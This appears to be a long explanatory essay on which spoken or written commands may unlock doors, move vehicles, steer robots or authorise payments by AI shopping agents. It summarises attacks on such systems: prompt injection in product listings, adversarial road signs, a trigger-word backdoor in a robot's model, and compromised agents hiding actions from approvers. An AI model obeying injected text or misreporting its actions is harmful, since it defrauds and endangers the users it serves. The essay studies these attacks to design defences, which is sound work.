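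Amazon expects carmakers to block a customer's PIN after three wrong attempts in a row, until the customer resets it. The Ford service that Sugawara and colleagues tested on Google Assistant had no such limit. Amazon also expects carmakers to remind customers to change the PIN every 60 days. NIST tells agencies not to force regular password changes, but regular changes make more sense for a code that people say aloud in front of passengers.

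Once a customer has set a PIN, the carmaker may let her opt out of using it. A request alone could then unlock the car. The strict rule permits this, but it is a poor choice on a public street.

Amazon leaves carmakers to protect every other function, possibly including starting the engine. Neither the Ford nor the Tesla that Sugawara and colleagues tested would drive away on voice commands alone. But a petrol engine started by mistake in a closed garage can fill a house with carbon monoxide, so starting the engine should require the same check as unlocking, even if the car doesn't move.

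A wrong destination matters less when a person is driving. In cars with Google's software built in, drivers can speak to Gemini or Google Assistant to control Google's apps, including Maps. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes and that drivers shouldn't rely on it for safety-related matters. If the assistant picks the wrong town, the driver will probably notice and can ignore the directions. A driverless car would go to the wrong town, and its passenger may be asleep or a child. It should therefore change destination only after the person who booked the ride approves the change in their app.

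### An assistant that can't steer

Waymo has put Google's Gemini into the Ojai, its purpose-built robotaxi. Riders can use it to change the temperature, ask about the journey or learn the history of a monument. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) compares Gemini to "a helpful passenger" and describes it as independent of the Waymo Driver, the software that drives the car. Gemini has no access to real-time driving data. Riders can ask it to pull over, but it has no other control over the car's movement or route.

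Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) slightly overstates the separation between Gemini and the driving software by calling them "entirely" independent, because a pullover request does pass between them. This exception seems sensible, since a rider who feels ill needs a quick way to stop and the driving software can still choose a safe place. Gemini also stays inactive until someone presses its icon, so a shout from the pavement shouldn't activate it.

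*Here's the System Prompt* describes how Wong found more than 1,200 lines of instructions for the assistant in the code of Waymo's app before the company released the feature. According to The Decoder's *Waymo's leaked system prompt reveals a 1,200-line rulebook*, the assistant could adjust the air conditioning and the music but couldn't steer or change the route.

The rider's protection depends on Gemini having no connection through which it could turn the wheel, whatever its prompt contains. Waymo's statement implies that no such connection exists, but the company is describing its own product and doesn't explain how the separation works. Outsiders should test the pullover channel in particular, since it ought to accept a request to pull over and nothing else.

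| Power | What speech does in these products | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin comfort | Sets the temperature in an Ojai | A press on the screen |
| Unlocking | Opens a car through Alexa | A PIN, or confidence level 400, unless the owner has opted out |
| Starting | Depends on the carmaker | Depends on the carmaker, often a key to drive away |
| Destination | Controls the maps in an ordinary car | A driver willing to follow them |
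| Motion | Requests a pullover in an Ojai | Driving software that carries it out |

### A firefighter at the window

A driverless car should usually obey a firefighter who asks it to move off a hose, even though he has no account with the company, has no key, and is a stranger to the passenger, who may not want to move.

Robotaxis have sometimes failed to understand people directing traffic. An officer named Jones told the Police Executive Research Forum that Waymo's cars in San Francisco had "tremendous trouble dealing with human traffic control". One stopped for a motorcycle officer, then drove around him into the lane of a motorcade. Jones also complained that officers had no way to talk to the company from outside the car. Waymo (2024) reported that TÜV SÜD, a testing company, had independently reviewed its programme for first responders, but a favourable review of the whole programme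 does not rule out mistakes at particular junctions.

Since 1 July 2026, a California law, reproduced by FindLaw, has required any company whose cars operate with no human operator inside to run a telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach a remote human operator within 30 seconds. That operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Heavy goods vehicles do not need the device.

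The official's words reach a human operator rather than controlling the car directly. The operator has "situational awareness", in the law's words, and can ask why a supposed police officer wants the car in an alley, but the law doesn't specify how to check who is speaking. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that it meets these duties before it can get a permit. It separately requires the cars to meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands", a more general duty.

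Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024) predates the new law but gives an idea of the practice. Waymo asks callers for their name and agency, and for the car's number, licence plate and location. An officer who wants to drive the car must ask a Waymo representative to authorise manual mode, and must provide proof of identity "if requested". A name, an agency and a licence plate are weak evidence, because anyone standing beside the car can read the plate and make up the name and agency.

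The same guide describes a simpler control. The car won't drive itself while any door is open, so a firefighter can keep it still by opening one, and may break a window to do so. This requires no proof of identity. Moving the car is riskier, and the checks should get stricter as the risk increases. An operator could immobilise the car on the caller's word, look through its cameras before moving it a few metres, and confirm the incident with the dispatch centre before handing over the controls. The operator has to call the centre on a number the company already holds, because an impostor could supply a false one.

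### Two minutes to clear the area

California also lets officials order a whole fleet of driverless cars to leave or avoid a place. They send the company an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies the place, for example by address or intersection, and the company must direct its fleet accordingly within two minutes of receiving it.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) tells the public that cars inside the zone must leave and no more may enter. However, the two-minute limit applies to sending the direction, and a car stuck behind a fire engine may take longer to leave. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department changed its draft definition after commenters objected that it went beyond the statute.

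| | Voice link | Order to leave an area |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | An official near the car or on the phone | An official whose agency has arranged to send such orders |
| Deadline | Human operator within 30 seconds | Direction to the fleet within two minutes |
| Reach | Usually one car | Every car the company has in or near the area |
| Identity check in the statute | None specified | None specified |
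| Other safeguards | An operator's judgement | Prior set-up, a stated place and duration |

The statute allows the electronic order to arrive by "commonly available communication methods", which could include ordinary email, so its electronic form does not by itself make it secure. Its best safeguard is the set-up stage, when an official has to notify the company that he wishes to send such orders and the company has up to 30 business days to tell him how. That is ample time to register the agency and issue it a signing key, which the law permits but does not require. The company's software could then reject a forged order at once.

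A false order could empty a district of robotaxis and strand people waiting for one, but it can't send a car to a place the attacker chooses. An impostor on the voice link affects fewer people but might get one car moved exactly where he wants it.

From July 2028, autonomous vehicle companies in California must enable emergency officials to shut down or move vehicles remotely, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A company may have to pay up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks an emergency vehicle for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician. If officials' commands go directly to the car, no operator will be there to notice a suspicious one, so each command would need a credential naming the agency, the vehicle and the time.

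None of these arrangements lets an official's words override the physical limits of the vehicle. An officer with the authority to direct traffic can still send a tall truck towards a low bridge. Under California DMV's rules for heavy driverless trucks, a remote operator must follow directions from first responders when the planned route requires a detour. But if the detour conflicts with legal limits on height, length or weight, the company must ensure that the truck can park legally and assess whether it can safely take the new route.

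### Voices from the control tower

Aviation is the strongest counterexample to the strict rule. Controllers still give many instructions by voice over ordinary radio, with no cryptographic check on who is speaking, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can talk on the frequency. Yet section 91.123 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations forbids pilots to act against an air traffic control instruction except in an emergency or in response to a collision-avoidance system advisory.

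Suppose a controller has cleared an airliner to 10,000 feet and now says "climb and maintain 12,000". On the before-and-after test, her instruction expands what the crew may do, because they had no permission to climb to 12,000 feet until she spoke. Her job gives her the right to do this, but the crew's only evidence that she holds that job is a voice and a radio frequency.

The crew read the instruction back, and the air traffic controller corrects them if they have misheard. This catches a wrong number or a message meant for another aircraft, but it offers little protection from an impostor, who can listen to the read-back and answer "correct". Other checks help more. The real controller may hear the false transmission and will probably see on radar that the aircraft is climbing. Other crews on the frequency hear it too, and a pilot who finds an instruction odd can query it or reply "unable".

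These checks sometimes fail, and a crew can obey an impostor. In 2016 a man in Melbourne made hoax transmissions on aviation frequencies, and one of them led a Virgin Australia airliner to break off its landing. The manoeuvre was routine and nobody was hurt.

A genuine instruction can still be dangerous. In 2002, two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in Germany when a controller told one crew to descend, while their collision-avoidance system told them to climb. They followed the controller. The other crew was also descending, as their own system had instructed, and the collision killed 71 people. A digital signature would only have proved that the controller's order was authentic. Pilots are now expected to follow the collision-avoidance system when it conflicts with a controller.

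Aviation accepts unauthenticated speech because it is fast, works between aircraft of any age, and reaches trained pilots who know roughly what a controller will say next. Letting a language model turn the same radio messages directly into movements of the aircraft would remove the pilot, who is the main reason unauthenticated speech works safely. A model could still usefully transcribe the instruction and enter the new altitude as a proposal, which the pilot confirms before the autopilot acts.

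### A mannequin, a printed sign and an apple

Robots with language models have no experienced pilot between the command and the movement. At the GEEKCon security event in Shanghai in December 2025, researchers from the firm DarkNavy used spoken commands to exploit a flaw in the AI agent of a Unitree humanoid and take control of the robot. The compromised robot then spread the attack by short-range radio to a second robot that was offline. On command, a robot knocked a mannequin to the floor. The demonstration used real robots, but it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed, and the researchers had studied the product's flaws in advance.

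Written words can have a similar effect when a robot reads its surroundings. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues placed signs with misleading text in view of vehicles whose decisions came from models that interpret images. In simulated or recorded scenes, the signs' highest success rates were 81.8 per cent against a driving system, 68.1 per cent against a drone choosing an emergency landing site and 95.5 per cent against a drone looking for a particular vehicle. In indoor tests with a small real car, the signs worked roughly nine times in ten with GPT-4o. None of the tests involved a commercial robotaxi, and newer models may resist such signs better.

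Signs are difficult because vehicles have to obey some of them, yet a "road closed" board is also written language from a stranger and has no cryptographic signature. A car can compare a sign with its map, but the map will be out of date at new roadworks. It is better to consider whether the sign restricts or permits movement. A "stop" or "slow" sign only restricts what the car was already allowed to do, and wrongly obeying it usually just causes a delay, although a sudden stop on a motorway can be dangerous. A "proceed" sign should never override a sensor that detects someone on the crossing.

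Confusing signs can mislead a vehicle even without an attacker. In Phoenix, a Waymo car drove into oncoming traffic in a construction zone and ran a red light, which the company attributed to inconsistent signage. According to the dispatch record, a citation could not be issued to a computer. Body-camera footage shows an officer speaking to a Waymo representative by phone while the car was repositioned, according to FireRescue1.

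Researchers at Binghamton University in New York examined an attack that starts earlier, in the language model. Van Wonderen (2026), in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*, describes how they built compromised models that behave differently when a request contains a trigger word. In the demonstration, someone asked a robot to bring an apple to the cutting board and cut it, adding two meaningless letters to the request. The software turned the speech into text, the letters activated a different plan, and the robot cut a replica hand.

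The attacker needs access to the model before its buyer installs it, as with the tampered transcription models of Krčo and colleagues. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the Binghamton researchers, considers that practical because many robotics companies use models that others trained. Checking that the speaker is the owner again offers no protection, since a genuine owner could say the trigger without knowing what it does. The demonstration was a single staged case with a mock hand, so it doesn't show how reliably the attack would work in a kitchen.

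The researchers' defence, PROTEA, uses a second language model to judge the plan. The model checks whether each step serves the stated goal and tracks how the surroundings change. The tracking matters because steps that are harmless individually can be harmful together. In one of the researchers' cases, a robot puts somebody's lifesaving medicine into a cardboard box. If a later step threw the box away, a model that checked only that step would classify it as clearing up rubbish.

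PROTEA should catch many bad plans that a fixed list of forbidden actions would miss, because a kitchen robot's list can't forbid a normal job like cutting. But the judge is also a language model, so it can make mistakes, and a judge from the same careless supplier could have a hidden trigger too. It also checks only the plan, so if the model writes "cut the apple" and the arm then moves to the wrong place, the judge won't catch the error.

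### Limits below the language model

A robot therefore needs limits that apply no matter what plan it receives. These limits belong in the motion controller, the ordinary software and electronics that drive the motors. The language model can request a speed from the controller but has no command for changing the maximum.

Suppose a hospital cart can brake at *a* metres per second squared and takes *τ* seconds to react. If it is moving at speed *v*, it needs this distance to stop:

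*d* = *vτ* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

The controller measures the distance *D* to the nearest person and allows only speeds for which *d* is less than *D*. With *a* = 2, *τ* = 0.2 and somebody standing half a metre away, the highest speed is about 1.07 metres per second. If a misleading sign causes the model to request 3, the cart still stays below 1.07. The calculation contains no words, so there is nothing in it for a speaker to argue with. (Real controllers add a margin for sensor errors and for people walking towards the machine.)

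A fixed speed limit is useful even when the distance sensor fails, because a slower cart hits with less energy. Kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so limiting a 60-kilogram cart to 0.3 metres per second instead of 1.5 cuts its energy by a factor of 25, from 67.5 joules to 2.7.

Limits on force work in a similar way for an arm that hands over cups or lifts a patient's leg. They would have done little to protect the hand in the Binghamton demonstration, because a sharp knife needs very little force to cut. A robot with a blade needs a limit on where the blade can move. The controller could allow the knife to move only above the cutting board and stop it whenever a separate sensor detects a hand there. That sensor must be able to tell a hand from an apple, or else the robot needs a guard that keeps hands out.

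California already applies this type of limit to driverless cars. Under the California DMV's rules, a company must certify that its cars are incapable of driving themselves outside the area and conditions it has identified, so neither a rider nor the car's assistant can extend that area by asking. The company needs approval for an amended permit before it adds territory or raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

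The separation has to hold even if attackers take over all the software above it. After the takeover in Shanghai, a speed limit stored in the humanoid's agent software would have given no protection, because the attackers controlled that software. A better controller would accept new limits only in an update signed by the manufacturer, and might also require a technician to turn a physical switch. This slows legitimate changes, so a hospital that wants its carts to move faster during an evacuation would have to set up and test that mode beforehand, with a control that staff can reach.

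## Does a valid signature show that the user wanted the result?

A valid signature doesn't show that the user wanted the result, just as a hospital cart's speed limit doesn't ensure that the cart delivers the right medicine. AP2's signatures reveal any changes made to a basket after signing, but a language model put that basket together after reading text written by merchants. In 2026, researchers used such text to steer shopping agents to the wrong product, the wrong price or another customer's payment details, while every signature stayed valid. A buyer who reads the screen before approving can catch some of these errors, but several studies suggest that people often approve requests they should refuse.

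### One sentence in a product listing

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) describes a first test, run in January, that gave a shopping agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash the same request for outdoor basketball shoes 30 times. In ten runs without an attack, the agent ranked the products sensibly. In another ten, a product description contained an order to rank that product first, and the agent obeyed every time. In the last ten, a malicious user asked for other customers' stored details and got them twice. Ten trials per condition are too few to give a reliable rate.

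Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, followed in September with a much larger study of Google's own sample software for AP2. They assumed an honest buyer and a merchant who puts deceptive text in a listing, and they tested three attacks:

| Attack | What the merchant's text makes the agent do | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Look up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 trials |
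| Branded Whisper | Sign a basket with an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 trials |
| Selection Whisper | Choose the dearer of two displayed products | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 trials |

The sample agents use Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by default, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is its successor. Selection Whisper worked 23.3 per cent of the time on the older model, so the upgrade tripled the attack's success rate. The first two rates come from a third round of rewording. In the first round, Vault Whisper worked 32 per cent of the time and Branded Whisper 14 per cent.

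Vault Whisper happens before there is a basket, so no mandate exists yet to prevent it. Google accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug and was still working on a fix when the paper appeared.

### Why a false fact works better than a false order

Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper give the agent orders, which developers train models to ignore in outside text. Selection Whisper instead makes a false claim about stock, or about which product replaced which, and the agent draws its own conclusion. The agent can't simply ignore such claims, because it relies on the listing to learn whether the shoes are available.

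Recent Claude Opus models followed an order to promote a product in 3.3 to 4.4 per cent of scenarios, while xAI's Grok models followed it in more than half. When the researchers replaced the order with a false fact, 27 models from six organisations acted on it in 71.8 per cent of trials overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the order in 7 of 90 scenarios but acted on the false fact in 9 of 32. These figures suggest that models act on false facts more often than they follow orders, but the two sets of scenarios differed, so the size of the difference is not exact.

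Selection Whisper worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3 to 73.3 per cent. Larger models were not reliably safer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the more expensive product 67.1 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so 41.1 per cent of the time, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so only 1.2 per cent of the time. Opus 5 declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, asked the merchant about availability or proposed a third product. The result shows that a model can treat such a claim as something to check, although a merchant who lies in a listing could also lie in reply to a question. The study doesn't cover Gemini 4, which Google released later.

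Google's consumer assistant refused the most effective sentence in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the same sentence, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never did so when the page lacked the sentence. The filter seems to cover text that users type but not text that the assistant retrieves, and the assistant normally gets merchants' text by retrieving it.

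### A defence that can only flag the third attack

Louck and colleagues' defence relies mainly on checking the agent's actions rather than judging the merchant's text. Against Vault Whisper, it stops the agent from supplying a customer's email address when looking up payment methods. The agent sends a session number instead, and the wallet's software works out who is logged in, so the agent cannot name another customer.

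Against Branded Whisper, the software records every product and price that the agent displayed. Suppose line *i* of the signed basket has quantity *q*ᵢ and price *p*ᵢ. The software accepts the basket only if every line matches a recorded product and price, no quantity exceeds the request, and the total is

*T* = Σ *q*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

The checks treat tax and delivery as separate line items and also require the payee to be the merchant that displayed the product. They rejected all seven kinds of altered basket without a false alarm.

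They can't stop Selection Whisper. They rejected none of the baskets in 68 successful attacks, because each contained a product that the agent had really displayed, at its real price. The defence therefore also asks the buyer to confirm the purchase if she has set no budget and the chosen product costs more than the cheapest one that meets her request. This flagged all 68 attacks, but it also interrupted all 16 honest purchases in which a buyer without a budget wanted the more expensive product.

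Under Louck and colleagues' rule, setting a budget turns off the prompt, which must reduce coverage, although they write that it doesn't. If the buyer's budget is $150, a merchant can move the agent from a $110 pair of shoes to a $150 pair without triggering a prompt. The rule also misses a promoted product that costs no more than the alternatives.

### The sample agent without limits

AP2 relies on limits in the mandates to contain a manipulated agent, but software can enforce a limit only if somebody has set one. Google's release includes two sample shopping agents. The one for absent buyers fills in a list of allowed payees and a price range. The one for buyers who are present sets no limits, so the checking software has nothing to check and finds no violations.

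The reason for this difference is that a buyer who is present approves the exact basket. But then her reading of the screen is the only protection against a bad choice. Developers also tend to build on samples, and a product built on this one would have no limits until somebody added them.

Louck and colleagues tested limits on baskets that 27 models had already produced under attack. A payee list blocked all 634 payments redirected to the attacker. A ceiling at the displayed price of $349 blocked all 534 baskets in which the merchant had raised the price to $401.35. It blocked none of the 597 baskets with an unrequested extra, because the total hadn't changed. A tight ceiling also blocked all 567 switches to a more expensive product, but a generous one let them through.

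### A $50 camera and an $80 permission

A limit can also be wrong from the start. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, listed 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and scored each one for five ways of building a system around the protocol. The score averages two ratings out of ten, one for the severity of the flaw and one for features such as the agent's autonomy, and multiplies the result by 0.97. For misleading text that reaches the agent before signing, this gives

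0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 ≈ 7.2

Scores of 7 or more count as High, and eight threats reached that level in at least one arrangement. The scores are for systems with no extra defences, so they are useful for ranking threats but don't predict losses.

No complete public AP2 deployment existed, so the researchers built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. In one, a buyer wants a camera for at most $50 and won't be present for the purchase. The merchant's terms state that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent copies these details into the open mandate, which now permits a payment of up to $80 to anyone. A second model is supposed to flag the discrepancy, but its altered instructions let it accept deviations that seem justified. The buyer sees $80 described as headroom, gets no warning and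 approves. The merchant then charges $80, and every check passes because the payment is within the limit she signed.

The other four demonstrations also left the signatures valid:

| Demonstration | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A rival shop runs a tool with a confusingly similar name | It learns live transaction details and gets the credential provider to act for it | Tie each tool name to one server and verify the caller's role |
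| Several merchants share one credential provider | One merchant obtains a payment token belonging to another's customer | Record each token's merchant and check it |
| A fake service imitates AP2's official address | The agent falls back to version 0.1 of the protocol | Require an exact match, or stop |
| A thief with a stolen card number supplies false risk data | The payment skips an extra identity check | Accept risk data only if a trusted source has signed it |

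Falling back to version 0.1 matters because that version had weak protection against replay, the reuse of a mandate. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, simulated replays at eBay in February. Checking the signature and the expiry time stopped none of them, since a copied mandate has a valid signature and may not have expired. The researchers added a single-use number and a hash of the intended context:

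*h* = SHA-256(task, agent, merchant, scope)

The single-use number stops a shop from charging twice, and the hash, which covers the merchant, stops a thief from using an unused mandate at a different shop. Neither defence stops both attacks, but together they stopped every simulated attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per payment. AP2 has included its own replay protection since version 0.2, so February's baseline is out of date. Lan and colleagues leave manipulated agents as an open problem. For instance, these checks would not have stopped the $80 camera payment, because its mandate was new, unused and presented to the intended merchant.

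### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people approve 97 per cent of the permission requests from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove inattention. But in tests with dangerous commands, human testers caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent, according to the technology blog Hyrax. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier caught 89 per cent. Anthropic published this comparison to justify making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, the decline within a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

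Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. People probably pay more attention to one substantial decision than to a long series of small ones, though users may simply disagree with plans more often.

Some users stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do, with some reports involving both. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that the only alternative that commercial agents offer to constant prompts is often to have a language model review the actions.

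Programmers may not be typical. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who worked outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40.3 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. A second group, for whom a model handled the routine actions, approved 46.1 per cent of them.

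A third group first wrote rules on spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8 per cent of the actions outside the task. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because the third group saw only the actions that their own rules required the agent to ask about. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Letting it read private messages is harder to defend, but 17 of the 23 people asked in the third group allowed it.

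### A screen that the model doesn't write

Better screens help people who are paying attention. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent asks to send a file that it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the file name look fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

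| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The same, plus the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people whose only task was to review requests approved almost a quarter of the unsafe ones. The best screen also depends on software that records where each file came from, because the agent's own account could leave out a file's origin.

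An agent's account of an action can be false as well as incomplete. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compared a compromised agent's descriptions of its actions with cards that ordinary software built from the actual commands. In one test, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss and secretly copied in an outsider, but its description mentioned only the boss. All 15 language models acting as approvers allowed the email when shown the description and refused it when shown the card. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30 per cent from the descriptions and 98 per cent from the cards. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests shown on cards, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

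No people took part, so these results don't show what a tired buyer would notice. The researchers also simulated an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is on the screen. The card gave that approver no protection until the researchers removed the explanation.

A model's summary would be unsuitable for a trusted surface even if the model were honest. The text that misled the agent about the camera would also mislead its summary, so it could sincerely describe the extra $30 as headroom. The wording below is invented, but the right-hand column follows recommendations by Aviv and colleagues and Kodathala and colleagues:

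| What the buyer signs | A misled agent's summary | What the trusted surface should show |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum amount | "A $50 camera, with some headroom" | Up to $80. You set a limit of $50. |
| Payee | "Confirmed at checkout" | Any seller. You have set no restriction. |
| Expiry | (not mentioned) | The exact date and time |

Aviv and colleagues would have the surface refuse to sign when the amount is above her limit. The surface must therefore get her limit from a source other than the agent. If she typed 50 into a box, ordinary code can compare it with 80. If she only told the agent "at most $50", the surface has to rely on the agent's report of what she said.

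The surface should also identify the payee by something more reliable than a name the merchant chose. AP2's sample card shows that name, but the mandate limits payees by a separate identifier, so two different payees can look the same. The surface should make hidden characters visible and show every recipient. It must then sign exactly what it displayed. According to Aviv and colleagues, this can fail if the screen shows a summary that differs from the signed fields, or if an attacker covers the real request with a decoy. A passkey prevents neither failure, because the device that holds it signs the code it receives without displaying the transaction.

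Good cards don't solve the problem of too many requests. Kodathala and colleagues found that repeated requests still got past a simulated human approver in 45 to 60 per cent of trials, even with limits on how many the agent could send. Asking less often, and only about consequential actions, would probably help more than adding detail to the card.

### What the limit is worth

With a $150 ceiling, a merchant who switches the buyer from the $110 shoes to the $150 pair costs her $40. Her average loss is about $29 if the attack works 73.3 per cent of the time and about 50 cents if it works 1.2 per cent of the time. Both rates come from attacks that the researchers had refined, so an ordinary dishonest merchant may succeed less often. She is better off with both a better model and a ceiling, but only the ceiling still protects her if the developer switches to a weaker model.

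A price limit does little when the main harm isn't financial. If the user asks for a car seat for a newborn and a listing falsely claims that a seat for older children is suitable, the purchase could pass every check at a reasonable price. A list of acceptable product numbers would prevent this if she took it from a source the merchant can't influence. If the agent draws up the list from merchants' pages, the false claim can put the wrong seat on the list before she signs it.

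A valid signature can also make it harder for her to get her money back. In a dispute over the camera, the records would show that she approved up to $80 and that the merchant charged $80. Neither mandate includes the merchant's misleading terms or the price tool's reply, so she may have no evidence of how the limit was raised. Aviv and colleagues recommend tying such material to the mandates so that an investigator could see what the agent had read before it asked her to sign.

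## What may an utterance do by itself, and what should it never unlock?

An utterance can safely turn on a lamp, lock a door that opens freely from the inside, reorder the usual groceries up to a spending cap, or stop a robot. By itself, it should never unlock a street door, disarm an alarm, start a car or pay someone new.

### Seven rules

1. Words may use an existing permission but never add to it. Anyone can say "I'm the owner", and a stranger can write the same thing in an email the agent reads. For shopping agents, Aviv and colleagues would let a merchant's text report a price or fee, but it "cannot justify increasing a ceiling".
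2. The check runs outside the model. The best models of 2026 still followed some hidden instructions, whereas a verifier only compares fields.
3. An approval covers one exact action, works once and expires soon. Otherwise an agent can get approval for one file and run another, as happened in Jing's tests.
4. The approval arrives through a channel the model can't write to. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. The outsider who had requested the reset confirmed it himself, twice, in the same conversation.
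5. Every standing permission has a cap. A standing permission is one that a person grants in advance, within limits, for actions in her absence. Louck and colleagues steered shopping agents to bad purchases while every signature stayed valid, so the signatures alone would not have contained the loss.
6. A spoken PIN or password counts as weak evidence, because anyone within earshot learns it.
7. The owner can revoke every permission, and the system logs each grant and each use. A limit that suited her in May may be wrong in June, and without a log she can't show her bank what she approved.

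Many products don't yet follow the third rule. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that connects a model to its tools. In four of the eight they could test for changes after approval, the action that ran could differ from the approved one. None of the seven they could test for floods of approval requests limited the number of requests within a run.

### Four tests for a command

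The rules leave the owner to decide which permissions to grant. She can sort commands with four tests, assuming each time that the words came from a stranger or a misled agent.

She first asks whether the action increases or reduces danger. If it reduces danger, words are usually enough, because the delay in finding a phone could do more harm than a false command. Otherwise she asks whether she could undo the consequences, since reversing the device may not undo them.

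Next she estimates the worst loss. If it is trivial, a spoken or typed request is enough. If the loss builds up in small amounts, as spending does, a cap can keep it tolerable. If a single mistake could cause the whole loss, the action needs its own approval every time.

Finally, she asks who would bear the loss. An owner who lives alone can accept a risk to her own garage, but she can't accept one on behalf of neighbours who share her lobby door. If other people would suffer, she should choose the stricter treatment.

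| Command | Danger | Can she undo the consequences? | Worst loss | Who bears it | What the system should require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights on | Hardly changes | Yes | A little electricity | Household | Words |
| Lock door | Usually falls | Yes, if the door opens by hand from inside | Someone stuck outside in bad weather | The person outside | Words |
| Unlock door | Rises | Not a burglary | Theft or assault | Everyone inside | A key and a deliberate act at the door, or approval on a phone |
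| Disarm alarm | Rises | Not a missed break-in | Theft or assault | Everyone inside | Approval on a phone, or a code typed at the panel |
| Reorder groceries | No physical change | Mostly, by cancelling or returning | The cap | Account holder | Words, for saved items and a saved address |
| Pay a new person | No physical change | Often not | The account balance | Payer, sometimes the bank | Approval of the exact payee and amount |
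| Start car | Rises | Not carbon monoxide poisoning | A death | Anyone in the house | The same as for unlocking |
| Stop robot | Usually falls | Yes, by a deliberate restart | A dropped load or a trapped person | People nearby | Words from anyone nearby, plus a physical button |

The "words" rows still assume that the owner has enabled voice control for those devices. The tests can give different answers for the same command in different places. "Unlock" matters less for a garden shed than for a street door, and "lights off" could be dangerous on a staircase where someone is walking. If the answer depends on facts the system can't observe, the owner should classify the command as if the more dangerous case were true.

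### What a cap of €50 a day guarantees

Suppose an agent may spend €50 a day without asking, and its owner needs three days to notice that something is wrong. With *c* as the daily cap and *d* as the number of days before discovery,

loss ≤ *c* × *d* = €50 × 3 = €150

The number of attacks and the model's failure rate don't appear in this formula. Suppose an attacker fools the model ten times a day, each time into a payment of €40. He would take €1,200 in three days without a cap. The cap makes the verifier refuse all but the first payment each day, because a second would bring the day's total to €80, so he takes only €120. Even if he fools the model a thousand times a day, he can't take more than €150 over the three days.

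The guarantee depends on how the software adds up payments. If the cap resets at midnight, a fraud that begins at 11 p.m. on Monday and lasts 72 hours falls on four dates and could cost €200. The verifier should instead add up the payments from the previous 24 hours before each new one. It also needs one total for the whole household, since three assistants with separate daily caps of €50 could lose €450 over the same 72 hours. *ActWithin* (2026), a design for limiting wrong payments by agents, uses a single trusted execution point to keep count. That point checks the shared records and commits the debit in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests can't both use the last €50.

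European payment law shows that the strength of a limit depends on what it counts. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets banks skip strong customer authentication, the usual two-factor check, for contactless payments of up to €50 each, with a further limit of either €150 in total or five payments in a row. The European Banking Authority explains that a bank applies only one of those two further limits. A bank that counts payments can therefore let through five payments of €50, or €250 in total. A limit on each payment alone is weaker still, because an attacker can split a large sum into small payments.

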